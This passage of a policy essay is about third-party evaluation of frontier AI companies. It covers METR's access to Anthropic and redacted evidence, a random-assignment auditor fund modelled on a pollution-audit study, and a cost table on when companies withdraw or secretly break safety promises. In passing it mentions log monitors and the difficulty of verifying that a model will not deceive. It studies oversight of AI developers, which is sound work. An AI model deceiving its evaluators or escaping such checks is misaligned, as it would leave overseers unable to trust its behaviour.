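In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

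The better access led to a more critical finding. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy, so the company is still revising the standard others judge it by.

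According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. This is a reasonable compromise for trade secrets, but it makes the evaluator's independence more important because nobody else can check the reasoning.

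Making auditors more independent of the companies they check can make their reports more accurate. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some plants for a new system in which auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors became far less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

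AI companies could set up and jointly pay into a similar fund without waiting for a law, and someone outside the companies would assign the evaluators. Joint assessments are already possible, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A shared fund would need more evaluators than now exist, and random assignment makes less sense when only one or two groups have the necessary expertise.

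Evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies seldom make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. An evaluator can easily check whether a company kept a promise to send certain logs to a reviewer within two days, but can't cleanly check a claim that the model is unlikely to deceive anyone, however much access the evaluator has.

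### Withdrawing a promise

Some promises will turn out to be useless or harmful, and a company should withdraw these openly, because keeping them would also be theater. The objection is that a promise means little if a company can withdraw it whenever it likes. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that policies like Anthropic's would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. After the February revision, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable.

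The objection is correct about promises that a company can withdraw as soon as they start to cost money. But forbidding withdrawal doesn't solve the problem by itself, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose keeping a promise means delaying a model by a month, at a cost of $40 million. Secretly breaking the promise would cost the company $100 million in lost business if people found out. Withdrawing it openly would cost $10 million in bad publicity.

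| Arrangement | Keep the promise | Break it secretly | Withdraw it | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate withdrawal, 25% chance of discovery | $40 million | $25 million | $10 million | Withdraw |
| No withdrawal, 25% chance of discovery | $40 million | $25 million | Not allowed | Break secretly |
| No withdrawal, 75% chance of discovery | $40 million | $75 million | Not allowed | Keep |
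| Six months' notice, 75% chance of discovery | $40 million | $75 million | $50 million | Keep |

Without outside checks, a ban on withdrawing from a commitment only encourages the company to break it secretly. That is probably worse for its staff than an open withdrawal, because they would know about the broken promise and have to keep quiet. With good checks and a notice period, withdrawing no longer benefits the company on the current model, because it would face the month's delay anyway and get bad publicity too. It could still drop a bad commitment before the next model.

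Anthropic's February revision meets part of this standard. The company announced the change, explained it at length and acted before reaching the levels that would have triggered the strictest requirements. But it did not give six months' notice, and the timing of a withdrawal matters as much as the reasons for it. Giving that notice would have kept the old policy in force until late August, after the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold might not have triggered the old promise to pause, because the two versions of the policy set their thresholds differently.

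A company that sets its own notice period could also abolish it. Putting the period in the framework it publishes under SB 53 would give the state some grounds to object, though a court might decide that the company was free to amend the whole document. California could offer firmer protection by requiring notice before a developer weakens its framework. The law currently lets the developer make the change first and justify it within 30 days. Under the new rule, improvements could still take effect immediately. A developer could also immediately withdraw a promise that had become dangerous, such as one to publish the results of every security test, if an outside evaluator agreed.

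When the company withdraws a promise, the engineer's manager should tell her, explain why, and say what will replace it. Suppose the two-day review of suspicious logs proves impossible because most of them are false alarms. The company could tell her that it will now review only the logs that two separate monitors have flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. If it simply stops reviewing her logs and leaves the promise on its website, she will be in the same position as she was with the risk form.
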